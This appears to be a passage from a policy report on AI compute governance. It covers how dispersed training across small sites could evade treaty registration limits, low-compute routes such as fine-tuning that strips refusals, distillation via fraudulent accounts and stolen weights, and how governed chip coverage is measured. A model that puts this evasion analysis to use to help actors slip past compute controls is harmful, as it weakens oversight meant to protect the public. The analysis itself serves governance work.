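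The compute used in dispersed runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, dispersed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that networks of contributors will gather enough chips this decade. A state that owns its chips would not need to gather them from contributors.

A state could also use a few large sites instead of thousands of small ones. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI considers even a 10-gigawatt run feasible across 23 large data centres with dedicated fibre links. Over slower links, efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one. Google's benchmark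 results suggest a smaller loss at eight sites.

Based on Epoch AI's figure, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over eight sites would need about 43,500 H100s, instead of 29,000 at a single site. Each of the eight sites would hold only about 5,400 chips, and inspectors would be much less likely to find one of them than a site with 29,000.

### Simulating sites below the registration limit

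*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulates a much harder case, in which each site has at most the computing speed of 16 H100s, the limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The sites communicate over ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections, and a run lasts about two years.

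The simulator multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency η:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first factor, η_H, covers the loss from each copy of the model training on its own between exchanges, usually 2% to 10%. The loss from compression (η_comp) is about 1%, based on Covenant-72B. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, and its factor, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last factor, η_act, applies only when one copy is split between sites, which then have to compress the intermediate results they send each other.

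A further adjustment for model size accounts for the compute that small sites waste by training small models on too much data. The table gives the cheapest arrangements in the study. The chip ratios in the first three rows come from η. The ratio in the last row compares the simulated chips with a single cluster running for two years in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Chips relative to one cluster | Ideal single-site run of equal quality (FLOP) |
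|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 2.7 times | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 6.6 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 38 times | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Breaking the treaty's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore cheap, but reaching the frontier this way is not. The setup in the last row costs about 120 times as much as the one in the second row, but its model is only as capable as one trained with about three times as much compute. Rahman concludes that dispersed training can produce models as capable as those at the frontier, but the figures in the last column do not support this for sites this small.

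Rahman thinks the size adjustment is too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run. But the model in the last row is not a moderate case, since it trains on 51 times the ideal amount of data.

Slower connections raise the cost steeply. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 16 sites and $13 million of hardware at 1 gigabit a second, 168 sites and $119 million at 30 megabits, and 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. Latency hardly matters. Regulators could not easily limit such training by restricting bandwidth, because they would have to make everyone's broadband much slower than it is now.

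The estimates are least reliable for the largest runs. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to published experiments, including tests of DiLoCo and its scaling behaviour. Those experiments used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulator extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. For runs that split each copy into eight parts across 2,000 sites, a more cautious assumption about compression nearly halves the estimated quality-adjusted compute.

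Several assumptions favour the violator, such as ample fresh training data and a willingness to train for two years. Others may underestimate what the violator can do. Before Covenant-72B, for example, the simulator assumed only 16-fold compression.

### MIRI's limit on memory

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a forthcoming report on this threat. The simulation study is almost certainly that report, since it has the same kind of simulator, the same limit of 16 H100s per site and the same remedy.

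The original definition limited unmonitored clusters only by computing speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, which reduces the loss from averaging and the waste from excess data. The remedy was to add the draft treaty's cap of 1,280 gigabytes on the accelerator memory of unmonitored clusters.

The cap lowers the size of the largest model that an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. MIRI said the cap would nearly double a violator's cost of training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The later study also estimates that a violator would need five times as many sites, but that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost only about 50% more. Neither text explains why the cost estimates differ.

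The cheapest arrangements for both 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already use sites with exactly 16 H100s, which the new limit would allow. The limit would mainly affect runs between those sizes, and better methods for splitting a model across sites, such as those tried in Orion-100B, could reduce the extra cost for those runs.

The limit does have the advantage of burdening few others. Ordinary research workstations and single servers with eight H100s fall well below it.

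### Adding up an actor's chips

If an actor can combine small sites, a rule has to count all the chips the actor controls. A rule that applied to each site separately would exempt 34 sites with 16 chips each, although their owner has 544 chips in total. The cluster definition under President Biden's executive order had a similar weakness, because it counted chips together only if their links exceeded 300 gigabits a second. The draft treaty covers any chips that work together over a network, but inspectors who find one small site may be unable to prove that it is part of a larger run.

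The inequality for coverage needs only one change. If dispersed chips work with efficiency η, a run outside governance is possible when:

ηf(1 − c)S ≥ N

For a 10²⁶ FLOP run over eight sites, η is about two-thirds. If the world stock is 20 million H100e and an actor can gather a tenth of the ungoverned chips, this lowers the required coverage from 98.6% to 97.8%. Having to train across distant sites therefore reduces the required coverage very little when the sites are fairly large. The reduction is much greater for sites of 16 chips, but chips at exempt sites still have to count as ungoverned.

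A dispersed project can be caught in more ways. Rahman points out that it needs technicians to install and maintain equipment at every site, and any of them might report it. It also has to buy more chips than a single cluster needs, so a registry that tracks most chips is especially useful against it. Purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars are hard for a private company to explain. Inspecting one site may yield evidence about the others, but a run can survive the loss of one site, so inspectors would need to act at several at once.

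These obstacles are serious for 4,706 sites but much less so for 34. They also hinder companies more than governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state actors but not against states, and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against non-state actors and moderately effective against states.

### Split workloads in the cloud

A developer that rents chips could split a training run among several cloud accounts or providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to dividing a bank deposit into amounts too small to report. They propose that providers verify their customers' identities, record basic measurements of each large job, and share reports with one another or with a regulator. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Most of the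 measurements are already routine.

Seferis and Fist's method first flags any job that exceeds a threshold for total operations, operations per second or the speed of links between machines. If the law sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a single job might be 10²⁴, so that the parts of a split run are still flagged. The method then adds up each customer's flagged jobs that run one after another, and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total is too high, someone inspects the jobs. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because they consider a missed run worse than an unnecessary inspection.

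They acknowledge that the method could fail if simultaneous jobs needed to exchange almost no data. They thought this unlikely at the frontier, where even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a large and regular flow. Covenant-72B has since been trained with a reduction of more than 4,000-fold, although it is a much smaller model, so the data threshold would have to be set low. The scheme also needs every provider that could host part of the run to cooperate, and it does not cover developers or states that own their chips.

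## Routes to dangerous capability that need little compute

Training a strong model from scratch takes a great many chips, even if a project spreads the work over many sites or a longer time. A project needs far fewer if it builds on a model that someone else has trained, which it might download and train further, imitate, or steal. It can also get better results from a finished model by running it for longer. For some narrow scientific purposes, a small specialised model may be enough.

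Rules based on training compute handle these routes badly. Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, describes three problems. First, some kinds of training add much more capability per operation than others, so total compute can understate what a model can do. Second, developers use compute on work that the total often leaves out, such as running one model to generate training data for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. Third, a model's capability in use depends on its tools and how long it runs, and training compute measures neither. Epoch AI still thinks compute is useful as a first filter. Lowering the threshold from time to time would deal with ordinary gains in pretraining efficiency, but it probably won't solve these three problems.

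### Further training of a downloadable model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the model or train it further (fine-tune it). Fine-tuning can make the model better at a chosen task. It can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it, often easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models. Once people have copies, the developer cannot monitor their use, ban users or withdraw the model.

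Fine-tuning can take very little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.8 million chip-hours, of which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 5,000, or less than 0.2%. The company's cluster of 2,048 chips could complete that in about two and a half hours.

Larger improvements can take much more compute. The coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Composer matched two leading closed models on coding benchmarks, including one of Cursor's own benchmarks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute budget went on the additional training. If the other 15% was the original training of Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that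 would take nearly 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, and reinforcement learning would raise the number of chips needed.

This route depends on having a good base model and good training tasks. Cursor seems to have wanted a better base, since it is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing base

The first gains from using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason were large and took little compute. OpenAI's o1 answered 77% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably its base. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. It thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost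 no difference.

The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. DeepSeek's own figures for R1, the main version of the model, imply a smaller share. The company spent $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The added training therefore cost about 5% as much as the base model, and probably used an even smaller share of the computing operations because hardware utilisation is low in reinforcement learning.

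Further gains take more compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. A project also needs a strong base model and problems whose answers it can grade reliably. Still, an old base model can improve a lot, as OpenAI showed when it went from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining error. An open-weight model's abilities at release are therefore a poor guide to what someone could later train it to do.

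### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the training compute.

DeepSeek later distilled R1 into several smaller models from the Qwen2.5 series by training them on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through this data takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter student. That is roughly 1/5,000 of the student's own pretraining compute and 1/12,000 of R1's total. The student scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72% for R1, and 70% on the mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% and 29%, so the method works much less well on very small models.

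Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) examines how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities. The evidence is patchy but weakly suggests that distillation can match most of a teacher's capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. A fivefold saving would cut the 29,000 H100s needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run to 5,800. The saving could be much larger for a single narrow skill.

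Distillation does not require the teacher's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

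How much distillation has helped Chinese labs is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably, but argues that distillation is probably not crucial to their progress. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and a lab cannot get those attempts from a competitor's model. IFP, a US think tank, cites an American industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation would add about seven months to the US lead over China. American AI companies have an interest in a high estimate, and nobody has measured the effect directly.

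Both sides agree that distillation does not replace chips. IFP points out that a student model much smaller than its teacher gains less from distillation, so a chip shortage also limits how much a lab can gain this way. The teacher's owner can also restrict access to it or keep the strongest models private.

### Running a model for longer

An AI agent can use extra compute while it works to reason for longer, correct its mistakes or make several attempts. *More compute, more capability* reports that when AISI tested models with token budgets of different sizes, about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. A harder test called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

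Processing 30 million tokens takes little compute. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 30 million tokens come to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one 17-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. One H100 at 10% utilisation performs that many operations in 17 hours, although a model this large would have to be split across several chips. AISI paid about $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

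A larger token budget does not make up for a weak model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a trained model without doing any of the training. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. IFP considers such theft currently possible for well-resourced state-backed groups and says AI companies cannot prevent it. It expects foreign governments to make theft a priority if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research.

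Someone who steals a model still needs enough chips to run it and the software to run it efficiently. The stolen copy also falls behind as the original developer trains better models, unless the thief can train it further or steal its successor.

Better security closes this route more directly than any rule on chips. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million at full scale, or $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept.

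### Small specialised models

Some scientific models need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. One H100 could do that in about three months, and 16 could do it in less than a week. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of learning AlphaFold 2's rough design. Training it took four weeks on 64 older chips, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

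These systems show that a compute rule aimed at language models would miss some powerful biological tools, though the systems themselves are not weapons. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which begins monitoring at 10²² FLOP, would not cover a run the size of AlphaFold 2's. IFP cites research in which existing AI models designed working viral genomes.

Such a model depends mostly on things other than compute. Its developers need suitable biological data, and anyone who wants to use its designs needs laboratory skills and materials. As of mid-2025, studies had not found that AI significantly helped novices create biological weapons, according to IFP, although models have since improved at the practical knowledge involved. IFP therefore recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to the small part of pathogen data that is easiest to misuse.

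### How far open and distilled models trail

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The lag was six months under a stricter test of when an open model had caught up. Epoch AI expects both figures to understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with secret questions and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

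Open models have been catching up in cybersecurity. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, but only four to seven months for the two open models it tested in 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The leading open model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

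A distilled model may look closer to its teacher on benchmarks than it is in practice. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a plausible example. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judges that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model but was far from the whole explanation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the leading US models. K3 reached step 17 of the test The Last Ones on average, while the leading models reached step 28.5. In a test of writing attacks on a browser component, K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

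Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and someone who needs only one success could keep trying. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled copies never match the original's full performance, citing the cyber capabilities of the earlier GLM-5.1.

### Do these routes make coverage of large clusters pointless?

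The argument that low-compute routes to dangerous capability undermine hardware governance has three premises. The first is that once a suitable model exists, developing a dangerous capability takes little more compute. The second is that anyone who wants such a model can download, copy or steal one. The third is that rules on large clusters leave people free to do the remaining work on small ones.

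The table converts the examples into chip-days to test the claim about compute. The conversions assume 40% utilisation for training on H100s and 10% for running the cyber agent. DeepSeek's chip-days are for H800s, and the reasoning figure assumes the price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used for V3.

| Work | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| One 30-million-token attempt at a cyber task | 0.7 |
| Distilling R1 into a 14-billion-parameter model | 10 |
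| Training AlphaFold 2 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3 | 210 |
| Reasoning training for R1 | 6,100 |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 111,000 |
| Further training for Composer 2.5, if Cursor's 85% means what it seems to | 960,000 |
| A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million |

Most of the examples used less than a tenth of the chip-days of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so the premise that these routes need little compute is often true. It fails for Composer 2.5, with which Cursor was trying to match the frontier in a broad and commercially important skill. A project that wants to get well beyond its base model will probably need an amount of compute closer to Cursor's than to that of an ordinary fine-tune.

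Except for small specialised models, every route starts from a model trained in a large run, and open-weight developers need large clusters too. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If governance had covered those chips, it might have prevented or delayed the model that others can now download. A rule that stopped all larger pretraining runs would also stop the supply of better base models, although people could keep improving the old ones.

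Copying mostly reproduces existing capabilities, so a follower who only copies is unlikely to be the first to reach a new danger. There are exceptions, such as a version of Claude Sonnet that, according to Interconnects, outperformed the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus models. Copying an existing capability can also be dangerous, particularly in biology.

A small cluster can be used to do a lot of damage, but its number of chips limits how much work it can do at once. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s could make about 23 attempts a day at a 30-million-token cyber task, which is plenty for a criminal group. AISI estimates that agents need billions of tokens for tasks that take a person a week. At one billion tokens a task, 16 H100s could do the work of about five people, while 100,000 H100s could do the work of 30,000. More efficient processing of repeated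 text could raise both numbers by the same factor.

Limits on large clusters therefore constrain automated AI research, or thousands of simultaneous attacks, much more than one attack on one company. Even the leading companies may run short of chips for large-scale work, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

### Released capabilities and future ones

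Rules on large clusters cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. The open-weight models of 2026 will remain available, along with any improvements people can make to them using a few hundred chips. To protect against what these models can do, governments have to rely on other defences, such as patching software and screening DNA orders, and on limiting how many copies anyone can run.

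Hardware coverage can still delay the spread of capabilities that exist only in closed models, provided their owners keep the weights secure. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with action against distillation, could in the best case extend the US lead from about eight months to more than two years.

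The case for coverage is strongest for capabilities that no model has yet, if they require a large new training run, extensive reinforcement learning or a huge number of agents working together. But coverage has to include every developer that could train such a model and might publish it, because a state whose own chips are restricted could still download a model trained elsewhere. Coverage also has to be in place before the model is released. If chips with built-in enforcement become widespread only between 2032 and 2034, they will come too late to contain anything published before then.

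## Measuring what share of the world's compute is covered

The measured share of the world's AI compute that is governed depends on the unit used and which chips are counted, and these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

Suppose the world had 1 million GB200s (a type of Nvidia Blackwell chip), 1 million H100s and 1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and only the GB200s had a governance mechanism. Coverage would be 33% by number of chips, 47% by power and 60% by H100 equivalents (H100e). The last two shares use figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100e and a Trainium2 at 0.66.

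H100e is the best of these units for a rule about training, because a training run needs a certain number of operations, whichever chips perform them. But published shares don't always use it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute in H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch AI's ownership data by counting gigawatts, presumably because the chips in China perform fewer operations per watt than chips elsewhere.

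H100e is also a poor measure of how much work chips can do when running trained models, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. If every chip sold that year had carried a mechanism and no older chip had, mechanisms would have covered 62% of peak 8-bit compute but 78% of agent capacity.

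### Which chips count

Coverage can look much higher as a share of yearly sales than as a share of the total stock of compute. More than half of all AI compute ever sold was sold in 2025. A mechanism on every chip sold that year would have covered 100% of the year's sales but only between half and two-thirds of the stock.

The gap between having a feature and using it is even larger. Nvidia says it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, or about 7.5 million H100e. All of them can support attestation, and together they make up 38% of a 20 million H100e stock. But a year later, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if they were all Blackwells, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, or 1.3% of the same stock. A chip should count as governed only if its mechanism is switched on and someone other than the owner checks the results.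 Even that 1.3% might not qualify, since Fleet Intelligence was still optional.

The share covered also depends on whether the total includes chips that have been delivered but may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, only about 16 million of these were running, and if they take six months, about 12 million. In the six-month case, an inspector who covered every running chip could report full coverage while missing 8 million H100-equivalents in warehouses and half-built data centres, where chips would be easiest to divert.

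Counting worn-out chips in the world total understates coverage, but removing them based on an assumed lifetime is risky. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. A cautious regulator would keep a chip in the count until someone had confirmed that it was broken or destroyed.

### Estimating the world's stock

No government keeps a list of the world's AI chips. The most complete public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which works mainly from company accounts. For Nvidia, the calculation is:

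H100e sold = Σ (R × sᵢ ÷ pᵢ) × hᵢ

Here R is Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware in a quarter, sᵢ is the share of R from chip model i, pᵢ is that model's average price, and hᵢ is its speed in H100e. Nvidia publishes R. Epoch AI infers the shares from what executives tell investors, and the prices from press reports and analysts. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 a chip, that is 262,000 to 333,000 chips.

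Google's compute is harder to estimate because the company publishes no figures for its TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, reports its total revenue from AI chips and networking. Epoch AI estimates that about $12 billion of that came from Google in 2025. It then divides this by an estimated price per TPU, based on the cost of making the chip and Broadcom's likely profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin but $2,000 at 50%, so assuming the lower margin raises the estimated number of chips by a quarter.

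The table shows how the evidence varies among five makers.

| Maker | Main evidence | Sign of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | Model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips; Nvidia says 4 million and 3 million |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs | 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e in total |
| Amazon | Company statement of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips | Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 2.5 million |
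| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of shipments | 200,000 to 805,000 chips for 2025 |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Few reliable figures for the chip's speed |

Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million H100e and is the best documented part of the total. Even so, Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's own statement differ by about 850,000 H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e. That difference is enough for 29 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

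Revising an estimate can change the amount of compute much more than the number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36% but its estimate of TPU units by only about 5%, after experts told it that Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner than Epoch had assumed. A registry that recorded the number of chips correctly but not their models could lead to the same error.

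Epoch AI checks its estimates against the supply of components, since every advanced chip needs memory, packaging and silicon wafers from a few suppliers. Epoch AI reports that its figures for the most advanced wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. This is close agreement for market research, but an 8% error in a stock of 20 million H100e would be 1.6 million H100e.

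### The latest total and its range

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Applying that range to the whole stock at the end of 2025 would give 13 to 30 million H100e. The real range is probably narrower, because errors for different makers partly cancel out.

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow two- to threefold over the year, to 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of December. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch AI figure that more than 60 very large sites, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, made up roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute in July. That implies a total of about 44 million, near the lower end of the expected range, although some of the sites were still under construction.

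By the same figure, nearly three-quarters of the total compute was outside the known large sites, so visiting those sites could not confirm it.

### What the count misses

Epoch AI tracks chips from six designers. It thinks chips from all other designers, including Intel, Cerebras, and Meta and Microsoft with their in-house chips, make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, which would be less than 2 million H100e in a stock of 20 million. However, it describes its research on most of these designers as limited. The count also excludes gaming GPUs, unsold inventory, and chips from before 2022 (before 2024 for some designers).

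Chinese chips are poorly documented. The lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, from the US Commerce Department, may include only chips made entirely in China, though Huawei had also been using parts imported from TSMC. Small makers also matter. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025, each rated at 0.26 H100e. Together they equal about 29,000 H100e, which is only about 0.14% of the world's stock but is the size of the cluster needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

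Private purchases add more uncertainty about who owns chips than about the total. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers and resells them. Epoch AI therefore assigns a significant minority of chips to "other" owners, including research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and dozens of small cloud companies. Its ownership data also doesn't show which country a chip is in. The sales figures include smuggled chips, but under the wrong owner.

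Epoch AI has begun to estimate location from customs records. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made. Customs records are much less useful for finding a particular cluster, because they don't show where chips go after they enter a country.

### Why a small error matters

One per cent of 44 million H100e is 440,000, enough for 15 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ungoverned compute is the difference between total and governed compute, so when coverage is close to 100%, a modest error in either figure can far exceed the ungoverned amount.

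Suppose a regulator has registered 19.8 million H100e, all with working mechanisms. It believes the world's stock is 20 million, so it announces 99% coverage. The table shows what happens if the stock is actually larger.

| True stock (H100e) | Error in the estimate | True coverage | Ungoverned H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | None | 99.0% | 200,000 |
| 20.4 million | 2% | 97.1% | 600,000 |
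| 21 million | 5% | 94.3% | 1.2 million |
| 22 million | 10% | 90.0% | 2.2 million |
| 30 million | 50% | 66.0% | 10.2 million |

If estimated coverage is 99%, a 5% undercount of the world's compute means true coverage is less than five percentage points lower, but ungoverned compute is about six times the estimate. The 99% figure therefore means little without separate evidence about undetected chips, which better estimates of revenue and prices are unlikely to provide.

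A regulator could use manufacturers' shipping records to measure what share of the world's compute is covered. It could draw serial numbers at random and ask to see each chip, or proof of its destruction. If all n chips in the sample are accounted for, the regulator can be 95% confident that the missing fraction is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 29,000 of 20 million H100s were missing, it would need to account for every chip in a sample of about 2,100. If one sampled chip were missing, the sample would have to grow to about 3,300, with no others missing.

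This takes much less work than inspecting every site, but it works only for recorded chips. The test would not cover a maker that refused to share its records or secretly produced more chips than it recorded. Wafer and memory supplies would then be the main evidence of how many chips it had made.

### How fast new chips raise coverage

The simplest way to increase coverage is to put a mechanism on every new chip and wait. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and no old chips fail, coverage after t years is:

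c = 1 − 1/gᵗ

If the stock doubles every year, coverage reaches 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. The table compares this with other rates. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives the fastest, which is the average since 2022. The next fastest is Epoch AI's figure for yearly growth since 2024 in the compute that makers sell each quarter. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth rate will approach it too.

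| Yearly growth of the stock | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Twofold | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 31% | 42% |

In every row, the 20 million H100e that existed at the start are still ungoverned, and the size of the total stock doesn't affect whether they are enough for a run. If one actor can gather a fraction f of the ungoverned stock U, a run needing N chips is impossible when:

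U < N/f

To constrain a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP by an actor who can gather a tenth of the ungoverned chips, the number of ungoverned chips, U, has to fall below 290,000. If U starts at 20 million, nearly 99% of those old chips would have to fail, be destroyed or come under governance.

How long the ungoverned chips would take to fail depends on the few that last longest. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip likely lasts three to six years. If every chip failed at six years, the last ungoverned one would be gone six years after the mechanism became standard. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, a third would still work after six years, and it would take 23 years for the number to fall below 290,000. Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce N, perhaps sixfold a year, so the limit on U would fall much faster than the number of working ungoverned chips.

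If only a share a of new compute carries the mechanism and the total stock grows by a factor of g each year, coverage after t years is a × (1 − 1/gᵗ), which can never exceed a. With 90% adoption and a stock that doubles yearly, coverage climbs from zero to 79% in three years. Over the same period, the ungoverned stock grows from 20 million to 34 million H100e, if no old chips fail. A government could therefore report higher coverage every year while the compute available for a forbidden run also grew.

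Delay has an even larger effect, because every chip sold before the start date adds to the ungoverned stock. If the stock is 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, the low end of the range, and doubles each year, about 113 million H100e will lack a mechanism that takes 18 months from then to develop, and 640 million will lack one that takes four years. Adding a weaker mechanism by software to chips that already have the right security hardware could therefore reduce the ungoverned stock more than a stronger one that arrives years later, provided owners cannot simply switch it off.

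## Deciding which chips must carry governance features

A government that wants governance mechanisms on new chips has to specify which chips need them. The usual way to do this is to set a performance cutoff above which a chip must carry governance features or is subject to control. No US law yet uses a cutoff to require such features, but US export controls have used cutoffs since 2022 to decide which AI chips need a licence for sale abroad. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on the chips that export rules already control, so any chip that the export cutoffs miss would also be exempt from the location checks.

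### What the measures capture

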